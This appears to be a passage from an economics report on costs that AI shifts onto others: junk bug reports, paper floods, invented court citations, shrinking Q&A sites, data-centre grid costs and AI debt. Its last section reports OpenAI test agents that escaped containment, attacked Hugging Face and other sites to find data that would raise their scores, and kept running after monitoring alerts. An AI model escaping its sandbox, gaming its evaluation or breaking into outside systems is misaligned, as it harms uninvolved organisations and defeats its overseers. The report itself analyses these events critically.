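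Curl cannot ignore minor reports either. Researchers record security flaws in a shared public catalogue, and if curl refuses to list a real one, they can appeal and someone else will list it. Since 26 October 2026 the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders can share the work (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Public handling gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a known weakness, and curl's users bear that risk.

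AI can also do some of the checking. The bounty platform HackenProof sorts 70 per cent of its submissions with no human involved, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). If software dismissed 70 of the 100 reports in the example and kept all 6 real ones, people would spend 5 hours per real problem, close to the original 4. If it wrongly dismissed 2 of the 6, they would spend 7.5 hours per real problem found, and two flaws would stay open. The reports that the software dismisses therefore need to be audited, but the platform has little reason to publish an audit.

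AI has made bug fixes scarcer relative to bug discoveries. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies have funded since 2012, used to spend 80 per cent of its money on discoveries and 20 per cent on repairs. It paused new submissions in 2026 because that split no longer made sense, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have together given $12.5 million to help maintainers cope, daily.dev reports. This is the closest AI developers have come so far to paying for the flood of AI-assisted reports. But the gift is voluntary, and it pays for AI tools to sort reports, while curl's maintainers are asking for more developers.

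### Papers and preprints

Journals have the same problem but gain less from the extra submissions, because a bad paper rarely contains anything useful. The most detailed evidence comes from one management journal, *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to 2026. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions rose 42 per cent after ChatGPT came out, mostly because of manuscripts that scored high for AI-written text. Editors were much more likely to reject these manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. The study is observational, so other causes may have contributed, and it covers only one journal.

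Writing well used to take effort, so polished prose helped editors decide which submissions deserved a reviewer's time. AI now lets people produce such prose with little effort. A second analysis in the same survey, covering 18,787 submissions, found that acceptance has become a weaker predictor of a paper's later citations, which is consistent with editors and reviewers finding it harder to pick out good work.

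The repository arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap does not prevent growth in the number of people submitting one or two papers.

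A cap on submissions can still improve what reviewers see. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) models authors who know which of their own papers are best. Suppose each paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An author who has four papers and may submit two will send the best two, with an average quality of 0.70. If AI lets the same author write ten, the best two will average 0.86, and reviewers will still read only two. Authors do seem able to rank their own work. At one computer science conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did, though at another the typical author put the chance of acceptance at 70 per cent when it was about 25.

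Submission fees are the main alternative. If all authors responded to a fee in the same way, a fee that produced the same number of submissions would do slightly better than the quota, raising average quality to 0.90, because authors with an unusually good batch could send more of it. But a fee of a few hundred dollars is a much greater burden for a researcher without a large grant. In Lawford's example, the quota does better once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15 per cent around the average. As papers become more abundant, the fee has to rise to limit submissions, and it can shut some authors out entirely. Even so, *California Management Review* began charging in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough.

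Prachee Avasthi objects that arXiv's policy ties the pace of science to the time its moderators can spare. Avasthi (2026) argues that researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the work is still theirs. This is the best argument against any cap, and it is stronger for a repository than for a journal, since a repository only has to decide whether a paper belongs there. It suggests spending more on moderation, perhaps with money from the AI companies whose tools produce the papers, though none of the remedies that journals have adopted charges those companies anything.

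Marking AI text would do little to separate good work from bad. Provenance marks show where content came from, using signed records or signals such as a statistical pattern hidden in the wording. At curl, every report now involves AI, so a mark would not distinguish the good reports from the bad. Many honest researchers use AI to improve their English, so a mark on a paper would not show that the work is poor. Journals have asked authors to disclose AI use, but their policies have not produced reliable disclosure, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026).

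Reviewers use AI as well, which can add to the work. The same paper cites a report that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews at a major AI conference. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors, one editor noted that unusually long reviews may come from AI and give editors and authors more to read. The panel saw submissions rising but could not agree on whether AI was the common cause or whether quality had gone up or down. But at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Thakkar and colleagues randomly gave some reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, and 27 per cent of those who received it revised their reviews, which became longer and more specific. The feedback improved the checking but did not save the reviewers any time.

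### Invented citations in court

When a court filing cites a case, the other side has to look it up. Lawyers used to find mistakes of interpretation this way. Since 2023 they have also found cases that do not exist, because language models can produce a convincing name, court and date for a decision nobody made. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed close to 500 similar examples by October 2025.

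Responsibility is easier to assign for court filings than for bug reports. A lawyer signs the filing, has a duty to check it and can lose a licence, and checking that a case exists takes minutes. But a fine does not always compensate the people whose time was wasted. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay the court $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not noticed the inventions themselves. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the same year, a court-appointed official made two law firms pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs. Of the two orders, only *Lacey* compensated the other side, which also gives opponents a reason to check for inventions.

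Sanctions work less well on people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose and may have no money. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance sued OpenAI in a case involving one such litigant. *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a commentary on AI liability, reports the insurer's allegations that ChatGPT told a former beneficiary that their own lawyer was wrong, and that this person then used it to draft 44 motions with fabricated citations, in breach of a settlement. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 responding, or roughly $6,800 a motion. It is claiming $10.3 million, alleging that OpenAI practised law without a licence and wrongfully interfered with the settlement contract.

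OpenAI can reply that a person, not ChatGPT, decided to file each motion, and that people have always had the right to file bad motions without a lawyer. If a developer had to pay for every bad motion, it might stop its chatbot from answering legal questions, which would hurt people who cannot afford other advice. The insurer's best answer is that it never used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms, and that the litigant probably cannot repay $300,000. It also alleges that ChatGPT did more than type what it was told to. The insurer would still have to prove that the litigant would not have filed the motions without ChatGPT, a problem that a later section discusses.

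Few other victims of flooding will ever get as far as suing. Each bad report in the curl-like example costs the project $100, while filing a civil suit in an American federal court costs $405 for the filing alone. The senders are numerous, often anonymous and scattered around the world. The project also invited reports, and the law imposes no duty to send only correct ones. Nippon Life could sue because one person had cost it $300,000. If the same 44 motions had gone to 44 different companies, each would have lost about $6,800 and probably accepted the loss.

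### When people stop visiting the source

Feedback systems can also degrade because people stop contributing, which is harder to notice. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, supplied much of the text from which language models learned to write code. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity there with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 per cent relative to the others. The fall was similar among novices and experienced users, and the ratings of the remaining posts did not change, so ChatGPT was not just removing the easy or careless questions.

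The decline has gone much further since. New questions fell from more than 100,000 a month in late 2022 to only a few thousand by the end of 2025, according to the site's public data. AI did not cause all of it, since questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT and many users disliked the site's strict moderation.

Stack Overflow's lost advertising revenue is a pecuniary externality, like the sales any firm loses to a rival. People who ask a chatbot instead get an answer sooner and do nothing wrong. If AI firms have shifted a real cost, it falls on others. Suppose programmers have 100 questions a week, 90 about known problems and 10 about something new, such as a fault in last month's release. A chatbot can answer the 90 from what people have already written. When those questions leave the site, experts have less reason to visit, so they miss some of the 10. The programmers whose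 questions go unanswered are worse off, and so is everyone who meets the same fault later and would have found the answer with a search.

Current AI models can solve many new problems that no one has written about, because they can read a program's documentation and source code, run the code and test a fix. Developers also learn from their users, since a programmer who tells a chatbot that its answer failed has reported an error to someone who can correct it. They can therefore argue that the feedback system has moved rather than collapsed. But what a developer learns this way belongs to that developer, while anyone could read an answer on Stack Overflow, including people building a rival model. The public's loss of knowledge is hard to measure because nobody can count the answers that people would have posted.

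Wikipedia's decline is less dramatic. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen about 8 per cent in a year, which it blamed on both AI answers and younger people's preference for video. It worries that fewer readers will mean fewer editors and donors, but the fall in visits does not show that editing has fallen. Automated programs impose a more direct cost. Earlier that year, the foundation found that these programs, many of them collecting data for AI, made 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that its servers do not keep ready. The developers cause that expense and donors pay for it, so it is an externality even if Wikipedia loses no readers.

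News sites lose visitors when a search engine answers the question itself. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits with a summary. The summaries do not explain the whole gap, because Google tends to show them for questions that a sentence can answer. Google disputes the study and says the clicks it sends are more valuable than before. The loss matters most to publishers where reporting is expensive and a summary is enough for most readers.

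### Paying for what the models learned

AI developers benefit from healthy sources of information, but each would prefer that the others pay for them. Suppose a question-and-answer site costs $20 million a year to run, and its new answers are worth $10 million a year to each of five developers. Together they would gain $50 million, but none would pay $20 million alone to gain $10 million. Firms face the same problem when they train junior workers whom rivals can then hire.

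A source that can block AI programs can solve part of this problem by selling access. Stack Overflow has sold access to its archive to Google and OpenAI, and large news publishers have signed licensing deals. Since 2025 the network company Cloudflare has let websites charge AI programs for each page they collect. These payments go to the site's owner, not to the volunteers who wrote the answers. When Stack Overflow signed with OpenAI, some users tried to delete their contributions in protest, and the site restored them. Small publishers have little bargaining power. One that wants to stay out of Google's summaries may also have to give up some visibility in Google's search results, and few can afford the lost revenue.

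Wikipedia cannot stop others from reusing its text, because its licence lets anyone do so as long as they credit it. It sells large companies fast, reliable access, and the fees cover some of the cost of serving them but do not depend on how much they use its articles. Chatbots that name and link to their sources could also help by giving readers a way back to the site, though Pew's 1 per cent figure suggests that few will use it.

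Copyright gives authors a stronger claim, but *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows its limits. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use, but he did not extend that ruling to the millions of pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Buying one copy of each at $20 would have cost under $10 million, so the settlement was about 150 times the price of the books. Under Alsup's ruling, however, a developer that buys and scans books owes their authors nothing further, even if its model takes their readers. The settlement therefore gives developers a reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but it gives them no reason to help authors keep writing.

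Another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, saw this differently in the same week. In *Kadrey v. Meta* he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that in many cases it would be unlawful to train a model that floods the market with competing works, if the authors could prove the harm. That theory comes much closer to charging for depletion. But it would help novelists more than reporters or Wikipedia's editors, because copyright protects the way someone writes and not the facts, so a chatbot can give the facts in its own words without copying anything the law protects.

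Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could direct the revenue from an AI tax to the people whose work trained the models. Such a tax would not depend on copyright, and they expect legislation that waits for agreement on fair use to be slow. The government would have to decide which sources deserve the money. It could pay by past use, which rewards archives whether or not anyone still adds to them, or by new contributions, which would keep the sources active but would also pay people to flood them.

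## Grid costs and debt: who pays if demand for AI falls short

Volunteers rarely record the hours they spend checking bad bug reports, but electricity costs are easier to trace because a meter measures what each customer uses and a public regulator approves what most households pay for the network. When a company plans a data centre, the local utility may have to build lines, and sometimes power stations, years before the site opens. Faivre and Cen explain that if the site then uses less power than the company promised, or never opens, regulators may let the utility recover the construction costs from its other customers. A firm that overestimates demand for its AI can therefore leave households that never dealt with it paying part of the bill.

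American electricity customers have paid for unused construction before. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built nuclear reactors after spending about $9 billion, and their customers have been paying off part of the cost ever since.

### Why a data centre can raise or lower other people's bills

A data centre makes power scarcer, so more expensive power stations have to run and the wholesale price goes up. It may also need new lines, which may stand idle if its demand falls short. But as a new customer, it also helps to pay for the existing network.

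Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for its lines, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Each kWh carries 10 cents of fixed cost, the power itself costs 5 cents, and every customer pays the same 15 cents per kWh. Data centres then promise to buy another 2.5 billion kWh, which would raise the cost of the power itself to 5.5 cents. Any new lines they need would cost $350 million a year.

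| Situation | Fixed cost per kWh | Power per kWh | Household price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | 10.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 15.0¢ |
| They arrive and need no new lines | 8.0¢ | 5.5¢ | 13.5¢ |
| They arrive and need new lines | 10.8¢ | 5.5¢ | 16.3¢ |
| The utility builds the lines and they never arrive | 13.5¢ | 5.0¢ | 18.5¢ |
| They never arrive but pay 85% of their planned share of fixed costs | 11.2¢ | 5.0¢ | 16.2¢ |

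In this example households save money as long as the new lines cost less than about $190 million a year.

The half-cent rise in the price of power is a pecuniary externality, as it would be if a new steelworks had caused it. Part of what households lose goes to the owners of power stations that were cheap enough to run anyway. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper *Processing Power*, estimate that this part is roughly half of the extra money that generators receive. They also estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 per cent nationally by 2025, and by 15 per cent in northern Virginia.

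The cost of new lines is closer to a shifted cost. At the common rate, the data centres pay $270 million of the $350 million, and existing customers pay the other $80 million for lines they did not need. If the data centres never arrive, existing customers pay the full $350 million, and the steel and labour used to build the lines are wasted.

Planned data centres can also raise the price of power even if they are never built. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power stations in advance to be available, and it uses demand forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy. If a forecast includes sites that never open, households pay to keep power stations available for them. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, call data-centre growth the main cause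 of the record rise in PJM's auction price for 2025/26. AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's area, told households to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of data centres, according to Faivre and Cen.

### What studies have found so far

Researchers disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered household electricity prices, though most estimates up to 2025 are small. The most favourable comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study led from the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund. A simple comparison between states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore estimates the effect of data centres using the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. Fibre-optic cables follow the highways and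 data centres follow the cables, but today's electricity prices could not have influenced the plan. The study estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5 per cent, and that data-centre growth reduced the average customer's rates by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

That saving is probably too high. The study's estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the saving about 3 per cent. Comparing each state with itself over time gives an effect close to zero. The method also works only if, after adjusting for population and economic output, highways affect electricity prices in no other way.

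A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working paper, using utility data from 2010 to 2024, estimates that data centres raised US residential power rates by 2.1 per cent. The increase was 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities, with no effect at customer-owned cooperatives (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, also found an increase in a study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities that serve them. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that between 2020 and 2025 data centres added 0.17 cents per kWh to household prices, about 4 per cent of the total rise, and 0.54 cents to industrial prices, about 15 per cent of the total rise.

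A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month paid about $183 at the average price in July 2026. The MIT estimate would account for almost $4 of that and the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate for $1.70. Watten and colleagues' estimate of 6 per cent would instead save the household about $11.

Rana and his colleagues found that the increases came from colocation centres, which rent space to other firms. They found no discernible increase from sites belonging to the big technology companies. One possible reason is that colocation operators have to guess how quickly tenants will arrive, so the utility is more likely to build too much or too early.

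These studies offer little evidence about the present boom. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?* points out that Watten and colleagues' data stop in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity. In 2025 the average household electricity price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, though data centres are only one possible cause. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet".

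Zhou and colleagues modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres announced in Texas by 2030. From May to October, household prices would be 1.64 cents per kWh higher, or $16.40 on 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 per cent of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather, and it falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centres. Companies seldom build everything they announce, but in the model a quarter of the planned demand is enough to produce 0.67 cents of the 1.12-cent rise in wholesale costs.

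In the same model, the increase for households depends heavily on the rule for sharing costs. The lines would cost $2.7 billion a year, of which the data centres that made them necessary would pay about $0.8 billion. Texas divides the cost of its transmission network according to each customer's demand at the summer peaks, so everyone who uses power then pays a share. A data centre that switched to its own generators during the peaks could avoid most of its share. If all of them did, the household increase would be close to 1.87 cents, the model's result when the formula leaves data centres out. A 2025 state law requires a review of the method.

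Regulators elsewhere face the same choice. Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, discusses a report by the consultancy Brattle, which found that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6 per cent or raise them by as much as 9 per cent. Regulators control most of the factors that determine the effect.

It is harder to establish whether regulators get it right. Virginia's legislative auditor found that rates there charge data centres appropriately for the costs they cause, and AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* cites this finding in the industry's defence. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that such findings are almost impossible to verify, because dividing a utility's costs among its customers depends on debatable accounting. Savings may not reach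 households either. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of applying for rates using new, higher costs but old, lower sales figures. In the example above, a utility that spread its $1.35 billion over the old 10 billion kWh would charge 13.5 cents per kWh for the network instead of 10.8, and would collect about $340 million a year more than its costs.

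Lower-income rural households bear a disproportionate share of this burden, according to a study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

### Ohio's minimum bill

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered the utility AEP Ohio to introduce a special tariff for data centres. New sites and expansions of more than 25 megawatts (MW) must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The minimum was 65 per cent under the earlier tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. PUCO (2025) presented the order as a safeguard for the utility's other customers.

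Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a site that contracts for 500 MW and uses 200 MW pays for 425 MW, or 85 per cent of its contract. The cost of the other 75 MW falls on the utility's other customers, or on its owners until the regulator next adjusts its rates. With a 65 per cent minimum, other customers would cover 175 MW, and with no minimum they would cover 300 MW. If the lines cost $120,000 a year for each MW, the tariff reduces other customers' bill for this one site from $36 million a year to $9 million. Spread over roughly 1.5 million customers, that is $6 a year each instead of $24.

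A customer can take up to four years to build up its demand and must then stay for eight more. In the first year it may contract for as little as half its final capacity, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. Power Magazine reported that the settlement PUCO adopted lets a customer leave five years after the build-up if it pays three years of minimum charges. With a four-year build-up, a company that leaves after year nine still pays the minimum charges for years ten to twelve, so it saves nothing on those charges by leaving early.

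The longer-term risk stays with other customers, because transmission lines last for decades. If the utility recovers their cost evenly over 40 years, a data centre that leaves after 12 has paid for at most 30 per cent of the lines built for it, or about a quarter if it paid only the minimum. That matters if no one else needs the lines. The tariff also targets only transmission costs, so it does nothing about higher wholesale prices or auctions that buy too much capacity.

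A minimum bill offers little protection if the company that owes it goes bankrupt. AEP Ohio therefore asks for more collateral from data centres without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves. Taking security in advance is a sensible precaution when a firm may turn out to be judgment-proof.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) criticises the tariff because neither the utility nor the regulator offered any analysis showing that other customers needed protection. The association's expert witness testified that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs, and AEP told investors that contractual minimums were raising its revenue. The tariff could raise costs by making it safer for the utility to build too much. American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, and other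 customers still bear the risk for the 15 per cent that the minimum does not cover and for everything after year 12. But the minimum also gives companies a reason not to reserve capacity they doubt they will use, which should reduce overbuilding.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also opposed the settlement. They can fairly object that the tariff would not apply to a factory that reserved 500 MW and then closed, even though the factory would leave the same kind of idle lines. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the companies' alternative would have moved more of the cost onto residential bills.

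### Taxes, tax breaks and pledges

Data centres use more than a fifth of Virginia's electricity. The state's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to that use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen. The tax rewards efficient chips and cooling but does not address the cost of idle lines, because the half-empty site pays tax only on the 200 MW it uses and a site that never opens pays nothing. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing reserved capacity if the aim is to make demand more predictable.

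Many states offer tax breaks to attract data centres, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. An exemption from a 6 per cent sales tax saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of servers, which other taxpayers have to make up. Defenders reply that the state loses nothing if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, and may gain property tax and construction jobs. That argument is weaker when neighbouring states offer the same break, because they may only be competing for sites that some state would have got anyway. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

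The companies have also promised to cover their own costs. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and more than 300 organisations had joined by October. Microsoft plans to seek electricity rates that cover both its power and the infrastructure it needs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades that connect its data centres and to cover electricity price increases that the data centres cause. Covering price increases goes further than most economists would ask. In the Texas model these increases make up two-thirds of the total, and households would bear that share if a company paid only for new lines.

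But such a promise is hard to check. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether data centres raise prices at all, so a company and its neighbours could reach very different figures for what it owes, and the announcements give no before-and-after comparison of bills. NetChoice's *New Study Confirms What We’ve Been Saying*, published by a technology trade group, treats Watten and colleagues' results as support for the pledge. But Watten and colleagues warn that the saving reverses if utilities build for demand that does not appear. A company is also least able to keep a voluntary promise when demand falls short, which is a good reason for regulators to turn pledges into contracts with collateral.

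### The same question about AI's debts

AI companies also promise future payments to firms that build computing capacity for them. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and a company growing that fast has to reserve capacity long before it needs it. If growth stops, it will still owe the money, and its suppliers, who may have borrowed to build, will bear the loss on whatever it cannot pay.

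Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $2 billion from its shareholders and $8 billion from lenders. Demand then falls short, and the site is worth only $5 billion. The shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Some of the money was wasted, but this is not an externality, because the people who lost it chose to risk it in the hope of profit or in return for interest. A household that pays for an idle power line did not choose that risk and earns nothing for bearing it.

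Pension savers are somewhere in between. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A pension fund that tracks the whole market buys these bonds automatically, and many savers never chose the fund. However, savers are paid interest for bearing the risk, and the largest cloud companies are unlikely to default. A saver who loses money can still complain about how well the fund explained its risks.

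When investors have borrowed heavily, their losses reach people who took no risk. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows $40 billion and buys $50 billion of bonds. If the bonds fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses half its own money. To get back to five dollars of bonds for every dollar of its own, it has to sell $20 billion of them. Those sales push prices down further, and other borrowers may have to sell too. Banks that lent to them take losses and cut back on new loans. A restaurant whose owner never bought a bond may then lose its overdraft, and its staff may lose their jobs. The restaurant and its staff had no say in the investment and no share of the return, so their loss is an externality, which no lender includes in the interest rate it charges an AI company.

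The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the maker's chips. If demand for AI then falls, the chip maker loses on both its sales and its investment. The report does not forecast a crisis, and it says that AI investment has supported global growth, that recent market swings have spread little and that Britain's financial system has been resilient. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, sees risks if returns disappoint or public trust weakens, but also credits AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up better than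 expected.

The Bank of England thinks demand for capital to fund AI may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make mortgages more expensive even for families with no connection to AI. This is a price effect, like higher wholesale power prices, so savers gain what borrowers lose.

Taxpayers would pay for a crisis because governments might have to rescue banks, and would collect less tax while paying out more in benefits. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt has already reduced governments' capacity to respond to shocks. Some of this cost can shift to taxpayers before a crisis begins. If lenders expect the state to rescue them, they charge too little interest for the risk, and AI companies build more than they would if lenders expected to bear every loss.

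Regulators can make lenders carry more of the risk by requiring banks to fund a larger share of their loans with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the state do. The requirement works much like the collateral that AEP Ohio demands. But some of the vulnerable lending that worries the Bank comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and mostly operate outside these rules. Tightening the rules for banks alone could push more AI lending into those funds.

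## Harm to strangers: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Households that pay for an idle power line can complain to a regulator, and lenders to an AI company have a contract. In 2026 OpenAI imposed costs on organisations that had neither, when AI agents it was testing got onto the open internet and entered their computer systems. The best-documented target is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software for more than 18 million developers.

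### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well new models could carry out cyberattacks and had loosened its usual safeguards for the test. In July the agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, for about two and a half days. According to a court complaint described in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, looking for data that would raise their test scores.

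There were signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July a second alert showed that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the test on 7 July, and the attack began on 10 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible. On 29 July OpenAI found a last copy still running.

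An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, though neither he nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI accepts with hindsight that "some early signals" should have led it to act sooner.

In OpenAI's defence, suspicious behaviour is less alarming in a test of hacking ability than elsewhere, since the agents were supposed to be trying to hack something. That is a better defence of the decision in June than of the one on 7 July, when staff already knew that agents had taken over a real system. Stopping would have delayed OpenAI's research, while most of the risk of continuing fell on outsiders. This is the same problem as the skipped check in the first section, except that nobody could have put a figure on the outsiders' loss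 in advance.

### What the victims had to do

Hugging Face first had to find out what the agents had done. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A person spending five minutes on each action would have needed about 1,400 hours. The total cost to Hugging Face is not publicly known.

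Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power, which Hugging Face's community would use to build defences. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The computing power would have benefited many possible future victims, but it would not have repaid Hugging Face for its staff's time. Coase's bargains also work best before the harm, because afterwards a firm has little reason to agree to one unless the victim can threaten it with a lawsuit or bad publicity.

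RubyGems, which distributes free code written in the Ruby programming language, had similar trouble in May. Researchers at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, counted more than 2,000 suspicious packages that arrived in two days. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious ones and closed new registrations until 16 May, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026). A member of the RubyGems security team wrote at the time that the team had been working on the problem for hours.

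The researchers linked the packages to OpenAI's agents only in September, and they say OpenAI had not told RubyGems before then (Willison, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees had not known of the link until the researchers found the evidence. OpenAI accepts that its agents used RubyGems, but says they were retrieving public information for harmless tasks. RubyGems says the evidence cannot establish whether AI agents published the packages. For four months, RubyGems could not have claimed its costs from anyone because it did not know whom to ask.

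By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). If each spent 40 hours checking its systems at $100 an hour, each would lose $4,000, too little to be worth a lawsuit, and together they would lose about $400,000. OpenAI spends more than that every day on its own review of its agents' actions. If the typical loss is close to $4,000, OpenAI could easily afford to repay these organisations, but they have little power to make it do so.

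Some of this work would have been necessary anyway. A site has to fix a security hole no matter who finds it, and a criminal might have found it first. A researcher who reports a hole without using it helps the owner. So OpenAI has shifted only the cost of the extra work of establishing what an intruder read, changed or left behind, not the cost of the repair.

### The Australian Medicare portal

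On 18 June an OpenAI agent asked to find figures on medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal is separate from patients' records, and the government has found no evidence that the agent reached them. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened (Stone 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*).

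Documents released in November show that OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, started checking it after the weekend and worked on it overnight. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's own procedures caused the nine-day delay, though a phone call from OpenAI would have shortened it.

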